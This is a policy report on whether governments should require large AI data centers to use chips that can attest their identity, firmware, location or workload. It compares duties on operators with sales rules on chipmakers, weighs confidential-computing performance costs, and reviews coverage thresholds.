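# Requiring verified hardware in large data centers

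## AI chips, their buyers and the two places a rule can act

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs); Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another example. Companies install thousands of these accelerators in data centers, buildings that supply racks of computers with power, cooling and network connections. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China. The European Union has placed extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

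Under these rules, officials have little means of checking where a chip is or what it is doing once it has left the seller. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that much of the trouble with US export policy arises because neither exporters nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip after export. As a result, the paper argues, the controls affect harmless and suspect buyers alike. Rules about training are similarly hard to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

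One proposed remedy is a chip that can supply the evidence. A legislature that wants such chips can place the obligation on either the companies that design and sell them or the companies that buy and run them. Knowing who handles a chip between design and use helps explain why this choice matters.

### From design to use

The H100 is an accelerator with 80 billion transistors. Nvidia is its chipmaker, meaning that it designs and sells the H100 but does not own the factory. TSMC of Taiwan, the foundry, fabricates the silicon to Nvidia's design. The foundry or a specialist contractor then packages the processor with its memory and tests the result. A server maker mounts the finished accelerators, commonly eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors and sells the machine, sometimes through a reseller.

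Chips can be diverted at any of these handovers. Several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro faced charges in 2026 of smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). In an earlier case that CNAS recounts, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

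The lawful buyer at the end of the route is usually an operator, the company that runs a data center and controls the chips in it. An operator does not have to own the building. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based operator, had a landlord in Malaysia. Megaspeed is under investigation over suspected chip diversion, which it denies. The landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

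The AI company that trains or runs a model comes after the operator. It sometimes has its own data centers but often rents. When it rents, its engineers send their work over a network to chips that stay on the operator's premises. Export lawyers call this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the hardware. A customer may be able to rent a chip that it could not lawfully buy. In the mid-2020s, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, companies headquartered in China could not buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in neighboring countries. The operator is the only company on the route that has both physical custody of the working chip and a contract with its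 user.

Some companies fill more than one of these roles. Google is both a chipmaker and an operator because it designs TPUs mainly for its own data centers. Accelerators of this kind are called in-house chips. A law that applies when a chip is sold has little effect on chips that their designer never sells.

The chipmaker, however, controls the design almost entirely, and the foundry works to its plans. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan made the same distinction in a June 2026 chip security proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which exempts companies that fabricate chips without designing them. An operator can install software, switch a feature on and keep records, but it cannot add a circuit to a finished chip. Unless it designs its own accelerators, it can influence the next generation only through what it agrees to buy.

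### Why large data centers

Training a large model takes more arithmetic than any one chip could do in a useful time. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Working alone at that peak, it would need

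10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds,

or a little over 300 years. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, would need about 1,160 H100s at peak speed. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 percent of the peak, an assumption made only for illustration, the number rises to about 2,900, and a training run ten times as large needs ten times as many.

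The chips also have to work together. Each one holds part of the model or processes part of the training data, and they must exchange results repeatedly for the calculation to continue. Slow connections leave them idle, so developers place them close together and join them with very fast links. CNAS describes a proposal that would limit cluster size by allowing each chip high-bandwidth communication with only a limited number of others. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required reporting on large clusters only if they exceeded both a speed of 10^20 operations per second and a network bandwidth of 100 gigabits per second.

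Large data centers concentrate expensive, power-hungry equipment in one place, which makes them easier to regulate. Ansari gives the standard argument for regulating computing power rather than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect the physical infrastructure that training runs need because it uses a lot of electricity; governments can deny people access to advanced chips; and computing operations can be counted, which gives at least a rough measure of what a model may be able to do. Larger data centers are easier to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents "hard to hide" and says governments could also trace chip clusters through distributors' sales records and interviews with technicians who know how to build data centers.

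Large sites are attractive to regulators because so much happens in them, and because a rule for small ones would be close to unenforceable. Enforcing a rule for small sites would soon involve ordinary consumer goods. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s, so anyone verifying the use of a few dozen AI chips would also have to establish that nobody had secretly put together 100 gaming cards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore begins by excluding as much equipment as possible that could not support a large training run, partly to spare people such as the owner of a personal computer.

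The building is still only a proxy for the activity that worries governments. A large data center may be training a frontier model, answering the questions of millions of users, or simulating the climate, and Ansari notes that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. An inspector who has found the building therefore still needs evidence about the chips inside. Size also becomes a less reliable guide over time because, as CNAS observes, any given dangerous capability requires less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. Ansari counts training spread over several sites among the main threats to the whole approach.

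### One feature, two rules

Attestation is a signed statement that a chip produces about its identity and state, which an outside party can check. Some online video games use a similar check to stop cheating. A security component in the player's computer supplies evidence about the machine's software, and the game blocks players whose machines fail.

Accelerators and servers count as verified hardware when their attestation meets a standard that a regulator accepts. One example is a check on a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The response time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. A legislature might want powerful accelerators to support this check.

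A government could pass a sales rule, also called a supply-side mandate, which requires chipmakers to build a feature into a chip before they sell or export it. If the rule required a location feature, Nvidia would have to develop it, satisfy the regulator that it works, and ship it on every chip the rule covers. Selling even one of those chips without the feature would break the law, whoever the buyer was. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, takes this form for exports. A sales rule alone does not require the customer to leave the feature switched on, and it does not cover the installed base, the chips already in data centers when the rule takes effect.

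The legislature could instead impose an operator duty, a legal obligation on companies that run large data centers to use verified hardware. The required feature is the same, but Nvidia has no obligation and may keep selling chips that cannot pass a location check. An operator commits the offense when it runs an unverified chip in its data center, and it pays the penalty. The duty can reach the installed base, provided that the older chips can pass the check, perhaps after a software update. It can also cover in-house chips, and it applies whatever country the chipmaker is in. But it misses every buyer below the size threshold and every data center in a country that has not passed the law.

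Suppose a chipmaker sells a million accelerators a year, 600,000 of them to operators under the duty. A sales rule without exceptions applies to all one million. Under the operator duty, the covered share, meaning the fraction of the chipmaker's sales that goes to regulated buyers, is 60 percent, and those 600,000 sales become guaranteed demand that only compliant chips can meet. The chipmaker might then put the feature in every chip, or make a verified version for regulated buyers and a plain one for everybody else. If no competitor has a verified chip, it might instead do nothing and wait for the regulator to give way, since a government that wants data centers built will not keep them empty for long.

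Proposals do not always separate the two instruments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends policies that would "create a demand for the technology", including both export requirements and attestation requirements in data center security standards such as FedRAMP, which the US government applies to cloud services. It also points out that no applicable standard exists for many of the components, such as tamper protection suitable for AI chips. This would be an early obstacle to any duty on operators, because a regulator would need to decide what counts as verification before barring unverified chips.

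There is also disagreement about whether a chip's current holder should be responsible for it. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends that a single entity know where each exported chip is supposed to be and verify its location, even if the chip changes hands several times. It suggests the Commerce Department's export control agency, the chip designers or trusted third parties for this role, but not operators. If a rule simply made operators responsible, that duty would pass from owner to owner with the chip, and a dishonest owner would be reporting on itself. This objection is serious where smuggling is the concern, but weaker for a large, well-known company that has no plans to move its chips and whose regulator mainly wants to know what the chips are doing.

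### The question and its timing

A rule could bar large buyers from unverified chips, or it could order chipmakers to change the chips. The question is whether the first approach would do more to get a working feature into chipmakers' products sooner or more securely than otherwise.

The argument for working through buyers is that chipmakers want to keep their large customers, some of whom already want better hardware security. CNAS reports that leading AI developers have asked for higher security standards, and much of the engineering that would protect their models from theft would also make attestation more trustworthy. Rules on chipmakers can also exclude many data centers. Huizenga's amendment, for example, expressly does not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would not cover American data centers.

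But the chipmaker may have more bargaining power than its buyers. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Southeast Asian cloud companies must enroll in Nvidia's tracking system if they want official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. In that market, the chipmaker influences the operators. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes to buyers not covered by an operator duty, a legal bar on some of its customers would mostly burden those customers rather than Nvidia. The duty's effect on Nvidia therefore depends largely on how much of the market it covers and whether another company is ready to supply verified chips.

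Governments are choosing between these instruments now. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department released an export rule with obligations for both data center operators and hardware suppliers. By December 1, the leaders of both parties in the House had voiced support for adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Nvidia announced on November 30 that specialist GPU cloud companies outside the United States must use its location-checking system, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as Mollman reported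 in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

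## What a chip can prove about itself

A duty on operators and a rule on sales would both rely on attestation. Nvidia and AMD already sell accelerators that can produce the signed statements attestation requires. But these statements cover less than some proposals assume, and a legislature can sensibly demand only what a chip can prove.

### How attestation works

Attestation uses digital signatures, which depend on a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The chip signs a message with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message. The chipmaker can share the public key freely because it does not reveal the private one.

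For an Nvidia accelerator, the process has six steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private key into the chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host machine never have access to this key.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed document stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports in real time whether a device's certificate is still valid, which matters if a thief obtains the key.
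3. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and it refuses to run anything else. The system also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the firmware.
4. The verifier, meaning whoever wants the proof, sends the chip a nonce, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
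5. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it. Because of the nonce, an operator cannot save a good report, change the firmware, and then submit the old report in answer to a new challenge.
6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

Nvidia offers to do the last step itself. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, explain that Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service receives the chip's report, fetches the approved values from a second Nvidia service, checks the signatures with a third, and returns a signed result. Even an outside verifier may depend on Nvidia's service. Intel's own verification service forwards evidence about Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia and returns no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. A regulator could run its own verifier, but the approved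 values would still come from the chipmaker.

A developer on Nvidia's forum described much the same sequence in a post titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A regulator would have reason to ask the same question. A matching hash shows that the firmware is a version Nvidia approved, but not what that firmware does or whether it has undiscovered flaws.

### Confidential computing

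The signed report identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the program a customer runs on the chip. Confidential computing extends the check to that program. It runs the program in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operator's administrative software. Nvidia introduced the feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell chips (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

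An accelerator receives its work from an ordinary processor (CPU), so the CPU has to take part in the verification. A suitable Intel or AMD CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the operator cannot read, and measures the software the virtual machine loads at launch. The accelerator supplies its own report. If the verifier accepts both the CPU's measurement and the accelerator's report, the customer can send secrets to the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

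Suppose a regulator and an AI company agree on a version of the company's serving software that includes a filter against misuse, and record its hash. A matching measurement would then show that this version started on a genuine chip, but not necessarily what happened next. Nvidia describes the check as typically a one-time event at start-up, and a program that passes it may later load other programs. The approved software would therefore need to restrict what it can load, and someone would have to inspect the code to confirm that it does.

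Companies developed confidential computing for customers who do not fully trust the operator. As Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, it lets the operator run a customer's work without being able to read or alter it. This complicates a rule that makes the operator responsible. The operator can show that its chips are genuine, but evidence about the work on them has to come from the customer, or at least with the customer's cooperation.

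### Five claims a rule could demand

A rule would have to specify which facts a chip must prove. The main candidates, roughly from easiest to hardest to prove, are its identity, its firmware state, its location, the size or type of its workload, and whether it has a valid operating license.

Identity is the easiest thing for a chip to prove because it requires only the fused key and the certificate. Nvidia has deployed this on Hopper and Blackwell. AMD (2025) advertises "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" on its MI350 accelerators. DICE is an industry scheme that derives a device's identity from a built-in secret and its firmware. AMD's sales brochure is evidence that the feature exists, but not of how well it resists attack.

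A chip can prove its firmware state with the same signed report, which a verifier checks against a list of approved versions. Nvidia publishes such lists, and its *GPU Claims* shows that the verifier's result covers the nonce, the status of the certificates behind the approved values, and an overall pass or fail. AMD's MI350 chips also run only trusted firmware, and AMD says customers can pair its MI350P model with AMD server CPUs for confidential computing. A regulator could use this proof to require security updates, by removing a version from the approved list once somebody finds a flaw in it.

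Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators raise a further problem because each company designs the chips for its own use. If Google or Amazon issued the certificates, chose the approved firmware and ran the data center, it would be vouching for its own compliance. CNAS reported in 2024 that Google remotely verifies that the chips running in its data centers have not been compromised. But CNAS did not specify TPUs, and Google's ability to check its own chips does not show that a regulator could repeat the check. The Nvidia and AMD documents do not show whether a TPU or a Trainium chip can give an outsider a signed report, so a regulator would have to establish that separately.

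#### Location

A chip cannot simply sign a statement of where it is, because it has no trustworthy way of knowing. Location verification instead relies on the chip's response time, and the server includes a nonce so that the chip has to sign a fresh reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200,000 km a second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance is

(200,000 km/s × 0.010 s) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

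The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Any time the chip spends preparing its signature makes the true distance shorter. If the signature took 2 of the 10 milliseconds, leaving 8 for travel, the chip is at most 800 km away. Fiber routes also bend, which shortens the straight-line distance further. But radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious regulator would treat 10 milliseconds as a limit of 1,500 km.

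A server in Singapore could check chips in a nearby Malaysian data center. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be there on either assumption. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away by fiber, so it could be in Hong Kong. But a slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved, because a busy network could cause the same delay.

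Even a fast reply shows only that a device with the right private key was inside the circle at that moment. It does not identify the building or the chip's user, who may be renting it from another country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting the key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

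CNAS wrote in 2024 that country-level location verification could begin immediately, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expected that chips would first need better protection against tampering. These positions may be compatible, because CNAS was mainly discussing smuggling and the other work assumes that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. Nvidia already runs a location check as company policy for some foreign cloud companies. The signed identity on AMD's MI350 chips could in principle support the same method, but somebody would have to provide the timing servers and the software that answers them.

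#### Size and type of workload

No accelerator on sale offers a general proof of how much training it has done, but some of the parts needed for one exist. Nvidia's H100 has performance counters that record arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic to other chips, and Ansari notes that governments could adapt them for reporting. He considers this the cheapest design but also the weakest, because the counters are meant for debugging and can be accessed through the firmware.

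Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Nvidia disables the performance counters in its full confidential computing mode, because an observer could use them to infer what a customer is doing. This mode gives the best evidence about which program started, but it removes a possible source of evidence about how much work the program did. A regulator that wanted both kinds of evidence would need a separate, protected meter.

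*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design in which an additional processor sits with the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that goes in and out. According to Ansari, nobody has published how much this would reduce performance, and on-chip metering still requires research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to become widespread enough. If the work began in January 2027, the first chips would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2031, and wide deployment would follow between mid-2032 and early 2035. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate for one version, that engineers could design and test it in under two years and then fit it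 to existing chips.

Operators can partly distinguish AI training from other work today, but the evidence comes from their own instruments, not from a statement signed by the chip. Ansari reports that classifiers using power consumption, network traffic and processor activity have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs when users cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people who disguise their training, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads the work across several cloud companies.

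A physical restriction may be more reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text a model produces for its users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. An inspector who can verify the cables therefore does not need to see the code.

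#### Operating license

An operating license differs from the other four cases, in which the chip supplies evidence and a person decides what to do about it. With a license, the chip itself checks a signed permission and slows down or stops if the permission is missing or used up. This reverses the direction of attestation, because the chip verifies a signature from outside. If the license permits a certain number of operations, the chip also needs a meter, which has the same problems as measuring workload. A broken license check can halt a data center, which is worse than the wrong number a broken meter produces.

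One design that Ansari reviews would place about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each controlling an essential circuit and requiring its own proof of permission. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 400 million, or half a percent of the number on an H100. An attacker would have to disable many blocks, although each is exposed on the chip's surface without an enclosure. The blocks would take up little space, but Ansari ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms he studied. Companies now sell more limited controls. CNAS mentions licenses that let some firms remotely deactivate particular chip features, which is far from a public authority controlling whether the whole chip runs.

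A law that takes effect in 2027 could therefore realistically require Nvidia and AMD chips to prove their identity and firmware state. Requiring proof of location is also realistic if the aim is to counter ordinary smuggling. A requirement to prove workload or hold an operating license would have to begin years later, or apply only to chips that nobody has built yet.

### What confidential computing costs

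Proving a chip's identity and firmware takes very little computing time because the start-up check adds no delay to later requests. Confidential computing takes more because it encrypts all data leaving a protected chip, but arithmetic inside the chip is almost unaffected. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell accelerator, still multiplied large matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed.

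Performance drops when data moves. Asad and Grunseid found that each piece of work the CPU sent to a B200, another Blackwell chip, took about 12 microseconds longer. Links between B200s lost roughly 10 to 18 percent of their bandwidth. The effect on a complete job depends on how often it sends work to the chips and moves data between them, which is why published figures differ so much.

| Test | Hardware | Work | Slowdown with confidential computing on |
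|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s in one server | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 1.5% with 4 chips, about 3% with 8 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving an 8-billion-parameter model, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s in one server | Training at 16-bit precision | Each step 11–13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s in one server | Training at 8-bit precision | Each step 24% longer |
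| Yin and Wang | B300 | Serving four models at high load, default settings | 13.0–27.6% |
| Nvidia | HGX B300 server | Serving a 397-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid ran every test twice on the same machine, an Intel-based server with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential mode was on. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of that mode, although their employer, Confidential.ai, sells in this market. Yin and Wang work for Phala, another vendor, and most of their figures come from single runs. In one test, they recovered 57 percent of the lost speed by switching off a scheduling option designed for moving data in parallel. Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance in its article, but only two of the fourteen throughput results in the article's table show a loss of 2 percent or less.

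For serving models, much of the slowdown comes from software, and a competent operator can reduce it to a few percent. Training slows down more. If the 11 to 13 percent slowdown held throughout, a 100-day run would take 111 to 113 days. But that result comes from eight chips in one server, and a large training run uses thousands of chips in hundreds of servers. Asad and Grunseid point out that confidential computing blocks the usual direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, so data has to detour through the CPU. They did not measure the effect. A newer connection standard, TDISP, could remove the detour, but it was not available on the system they tested. The slowdown in large training runs, which matters most for a rule about frontier training, is therefore still unknown.

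### From one chip to a data center

Valid reports from 5,000 H100s show that those chips are genuine and run approved firmware, but not that they are the only chips in the building. An operator that wanted to conceal a training run would not report the chips running it. The reports also do not show which chips are working together. A regulator needs to know this because only a group of chips could carry out a training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

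Confidential computing cannot yet cover a whole data center. On Blackwell systems, it can join up to eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this to a full rack. Even within a single B300 server, Yin and Wang found that a customer can check each GPU and see whether the links between them are healthy, but cannot verify the routing tables that determine where traffic may go or the operator's software that configures the switches. The customer therefore has to trust the operator about the connections, even if every GPU passes its check.

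*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypted links between components as a remedy. Chips would be able to communicate only with identified partners, which would produce evidence of how a cluster is arranged. If a law required it, the same method could limit the number of connected chips. The proposal comes from a 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, who treat it as an open research problem because chip designs and network layouts vary widely.

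In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, defines verifiability as the ability of an operator or user to make checkable claims to third parties about how a data center is set up and what it is doing. He would extend attestation from individual CPUs, GPUs and network chips to all the equipment in the building together, and add verifiable physical security, including controls on who enters and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view.

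Each addition addresses a different weakness in the 5,000 reports. Attestation by the network equipment would help show which chips are connected, and cameras and entry controls would make it harder to bring in uncounted chips. With both in place, the operator could make narrower claims about its work. Aarne's examples include proving that a model runs with particular safeguards or has a certain general architecture, without revealing its weights. He says much of the technology exists only as a patchwork, and he presents the complete system as still needing development.

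A complete count would also allow what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, the verifier checks the entries, and the two then ask whether the unexplained hours could hide a violation. If the verifier can account for 98 percent of the time of 5,000 H100s over 100 days, 240,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At peak speed, that is about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, or 9 percent of the EU threshold. A single data center could not hide a threshold-sized run in that margin, but twelve of the same size could if they pooled their unexplained hours and managed to train across sites.

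### Attackers with physical access

Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some commercial attestation. Nvidia does not claim that its confidential computing prevents all such attacks, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats it does not cover. CNAS warns that companies do not usually design commercial security hardware to withstand a well-funded attacker who physically holds the device. This is a particular problem for a duty placed on operators, because an operator has possession of every chip.

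The reply is that tampering is harder to hide in a large, guarded and inspected data center than in a smuggler's warehouse with a few servers. A smuggler can work on a chip undisturbed for months, but an operator that wanted to hide a large training run would have to tamper with hundreds or thousands of accelerators, keep its technicians quiet, and leave nothing for an inspector to find. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras do, and need not make it impossible.

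This is a good reply as long as the inspectors are independent. Guards and cameras that the operator controls protect the chips from outsiders but do little if the operator is the suspect. The reply is also more convincing for a public company under domestic law than for a government that runs its own data center and is prepared to cheat on a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that physical inspection can often substitute for immature technology. For a domestic rule, a regulator with a right of entry could therefore accept today's attestation and use visits to check what attestation cannot cover.

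### Why a rule needs a standard, and who could write it

If a law required only "verified hardware", an operator could not tell whether its chips complied. A standard would have to define the claims, the form of the report, how long a report stays valid, how strongly the key must be protected, and what qualifications the verifier needs. For location, it would also have to set the longest acceptable reply time and specify who runs the servers. Aarne argues that without exact standards, legislators cannot require verifiability and governments cannot make agreements about it.

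Some of the necessary standards and protocols already exist. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry association, wrote the specification for the trusted platform module, a security chip common in computers. The specification later became a formal international standard. Mattoon, who co-chairs the association's Data Center Work Group, describes its current work on securing communication between a server's CPU and the module. Nvidia's accelerators use a published protocol, SPDM, to set up their secure connection with the CPU.

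Other parts are unfinished. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company's files of approved values for network devices follow a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force and may change when the final version appears. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company built its BlueField-3 network processor to an early Trusted Computing Group draft, so the chip reports its firmware hash in a field that the group's registry reserves for other data. A verifier that strictly followed the registry could misread the report from an uncompromised chip. A regulator that fixes the format too early may bar good equipment, but waiting for every draft to become final leaves chipmakers with no agreed target.

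CNAS recommends that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop AI hardware security standards with industry and with bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. NIST is a better fit for an American rule because it is a government agency that can draw on chipmakers' knowledge without giving them the final decision. An ISO standard would suit several countries that wanted to accept one another's checks. The Trusted Computing Group is well qualified to write the message formats, but its members include companies that would have to meet the standard, so a regulator should be wary of letting it decide how much security is enough.

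The list of approved firmware would have to stay outside the standard because the list changes with every security update. Nvidia now keeps that list for its own chips. A regulator would have to decide whether to accept Nvidia's list or pay for the expertise to maintain its own.

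## Which data centers a rule would cover

A law that places a duty on operators needs a size threshold above which a data center is covered. The legislature has to choose what to measure and what amount triggers the duty, and operators will plan their purchases around the threshold.

### What to measure

Executive Order 14110 of 2023 measured computing clusters in operations per second, the combined peak speed of their chips. This indicates how soon a site could finish a training run if nothing slowed it down. But a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so if a law doesn't specify the precision, the same data center can be rated at two different speeds.

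Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, mostly solves this problem. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832, and the 16-bit speed gives the same result. Chipmakers already calculate TPP for export purposes, so an operator could use its invoices to add up its aggregate TPP, the total for all its chips.

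TPP doesn't measure memory or the links between chips, although both matter for training. It can also overrate chips that are especially fast at low-precision arithmetic. National Law Review lists Nvidia's B200 at 36,000 TPP and the newer B300 at 54,000. The B300 scores higher because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster, but the two chips are about equally fast at 16 bits.

The number of chips is the easiest thing for an inspector to check, but a threshold based on it goes out of date quickly. A data center with a thousand H100s has 15.8 million TPP, and one with a thousand B300s has 54 million. A law based on chip count would treat the two alike and reward operators for buying fewer, faster chips.

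Electrical power has the different advantage of being visible to outsiders. Utilities know roughly how much each large customer uses, and a regulator can ask them. In May 2025, the Commerce Department advised exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts (MW), according to National Law Review. One drawback is that power also runs storage, websites and cooling. Another is that a fixed power threshold allows more computing with each generation of chips. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, network and cooling, then 50 MW can run about 36,000 of them. If a rack of 72 B300s needs 150 kilowatts on the same basis, 50 MW can run 333 racks, with as much TPP as 82,000 H100s.

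The amount of computation in one training run, which the EU's AI Act uses, is the measure closest to what worries governments. It suits a rule about developers, who plan the run and know its size, but not a rule about hardware. An operator has to choose chips months or years before it knows what its customers will do with them, and it may never learn how large a customer's run was. Chips now on sale can't be used to prove the size of a run either. A data center's capacity, by contrast, is settled when the operator places its order, which is when a duty to buy verified hardware has to apply.

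A data center's capacity affects how quickly it can complete a training run. A site with 758 H100s, working at 40 percent of peak speed, would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A site with 36,000 would need about eight days.

### Real thresholds compared

Governments and researchers have set thresholds for very different purposes. The 2023 order required reports on the largest clusters. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents to put nearly all AI hardware under monitoring. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a worldwide export framework that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, had several thresholds. Exporters could send one customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for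 small orders. For customers in favored countries, exporters had to file a certificate with the government once the customer's total reached 253 million TPP.

H.R. 9183, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in June 2026, would require operators of AI facilities above 50 MW to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The bill sets no verification requirements for chips, but its 50 MW threshold is a recent attempt in Congress to define a large AI data center.

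The table converts these thresholds into numbers of H100s, using 15,832 TPP per H100. For the power threshold, it uses 1.4 kilowatts per H100, on the assumption that all the power goes to AI. The range for the 2023 order comes from using both 8-bit and 16-bit speeds.

| Line | What counts toward it | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: 16 H100-equivalents | Chips in one cluster | 16 | Proposal |
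| November 2026 export rule: 12 million TPP | Computing supplied to companies from restricted countries | 758 | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders: 26.9 million TPP | Chips shipped to one customer in a year | 1,700 | Repealed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, certificates: 253 million TPP | Total chips received by one customer | 16,000 | Repealed |
| H.R. 9183: 50 MW | Peak load or rated capacity of a facility or connected group | 36,000 | Bill |
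| Executive Order 14110: 10^20 operations per second | Chips in one data center joined by fast links | 50,000–101,000 | Revoked |

The highest figure is about 6,000 times the lowest. As chips improve, fewer are also needed to reach any fixed threshold. By National Law Review's count, 12 million TPP takes 95 servers of eight H100s but only four racks of B300s. The 2023 order addressed this by requiring the Commerce Secretary to update its thresholds as needed, and a rule imposing a duty on operators would need to include a similar power.

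### The export rule of November 2026

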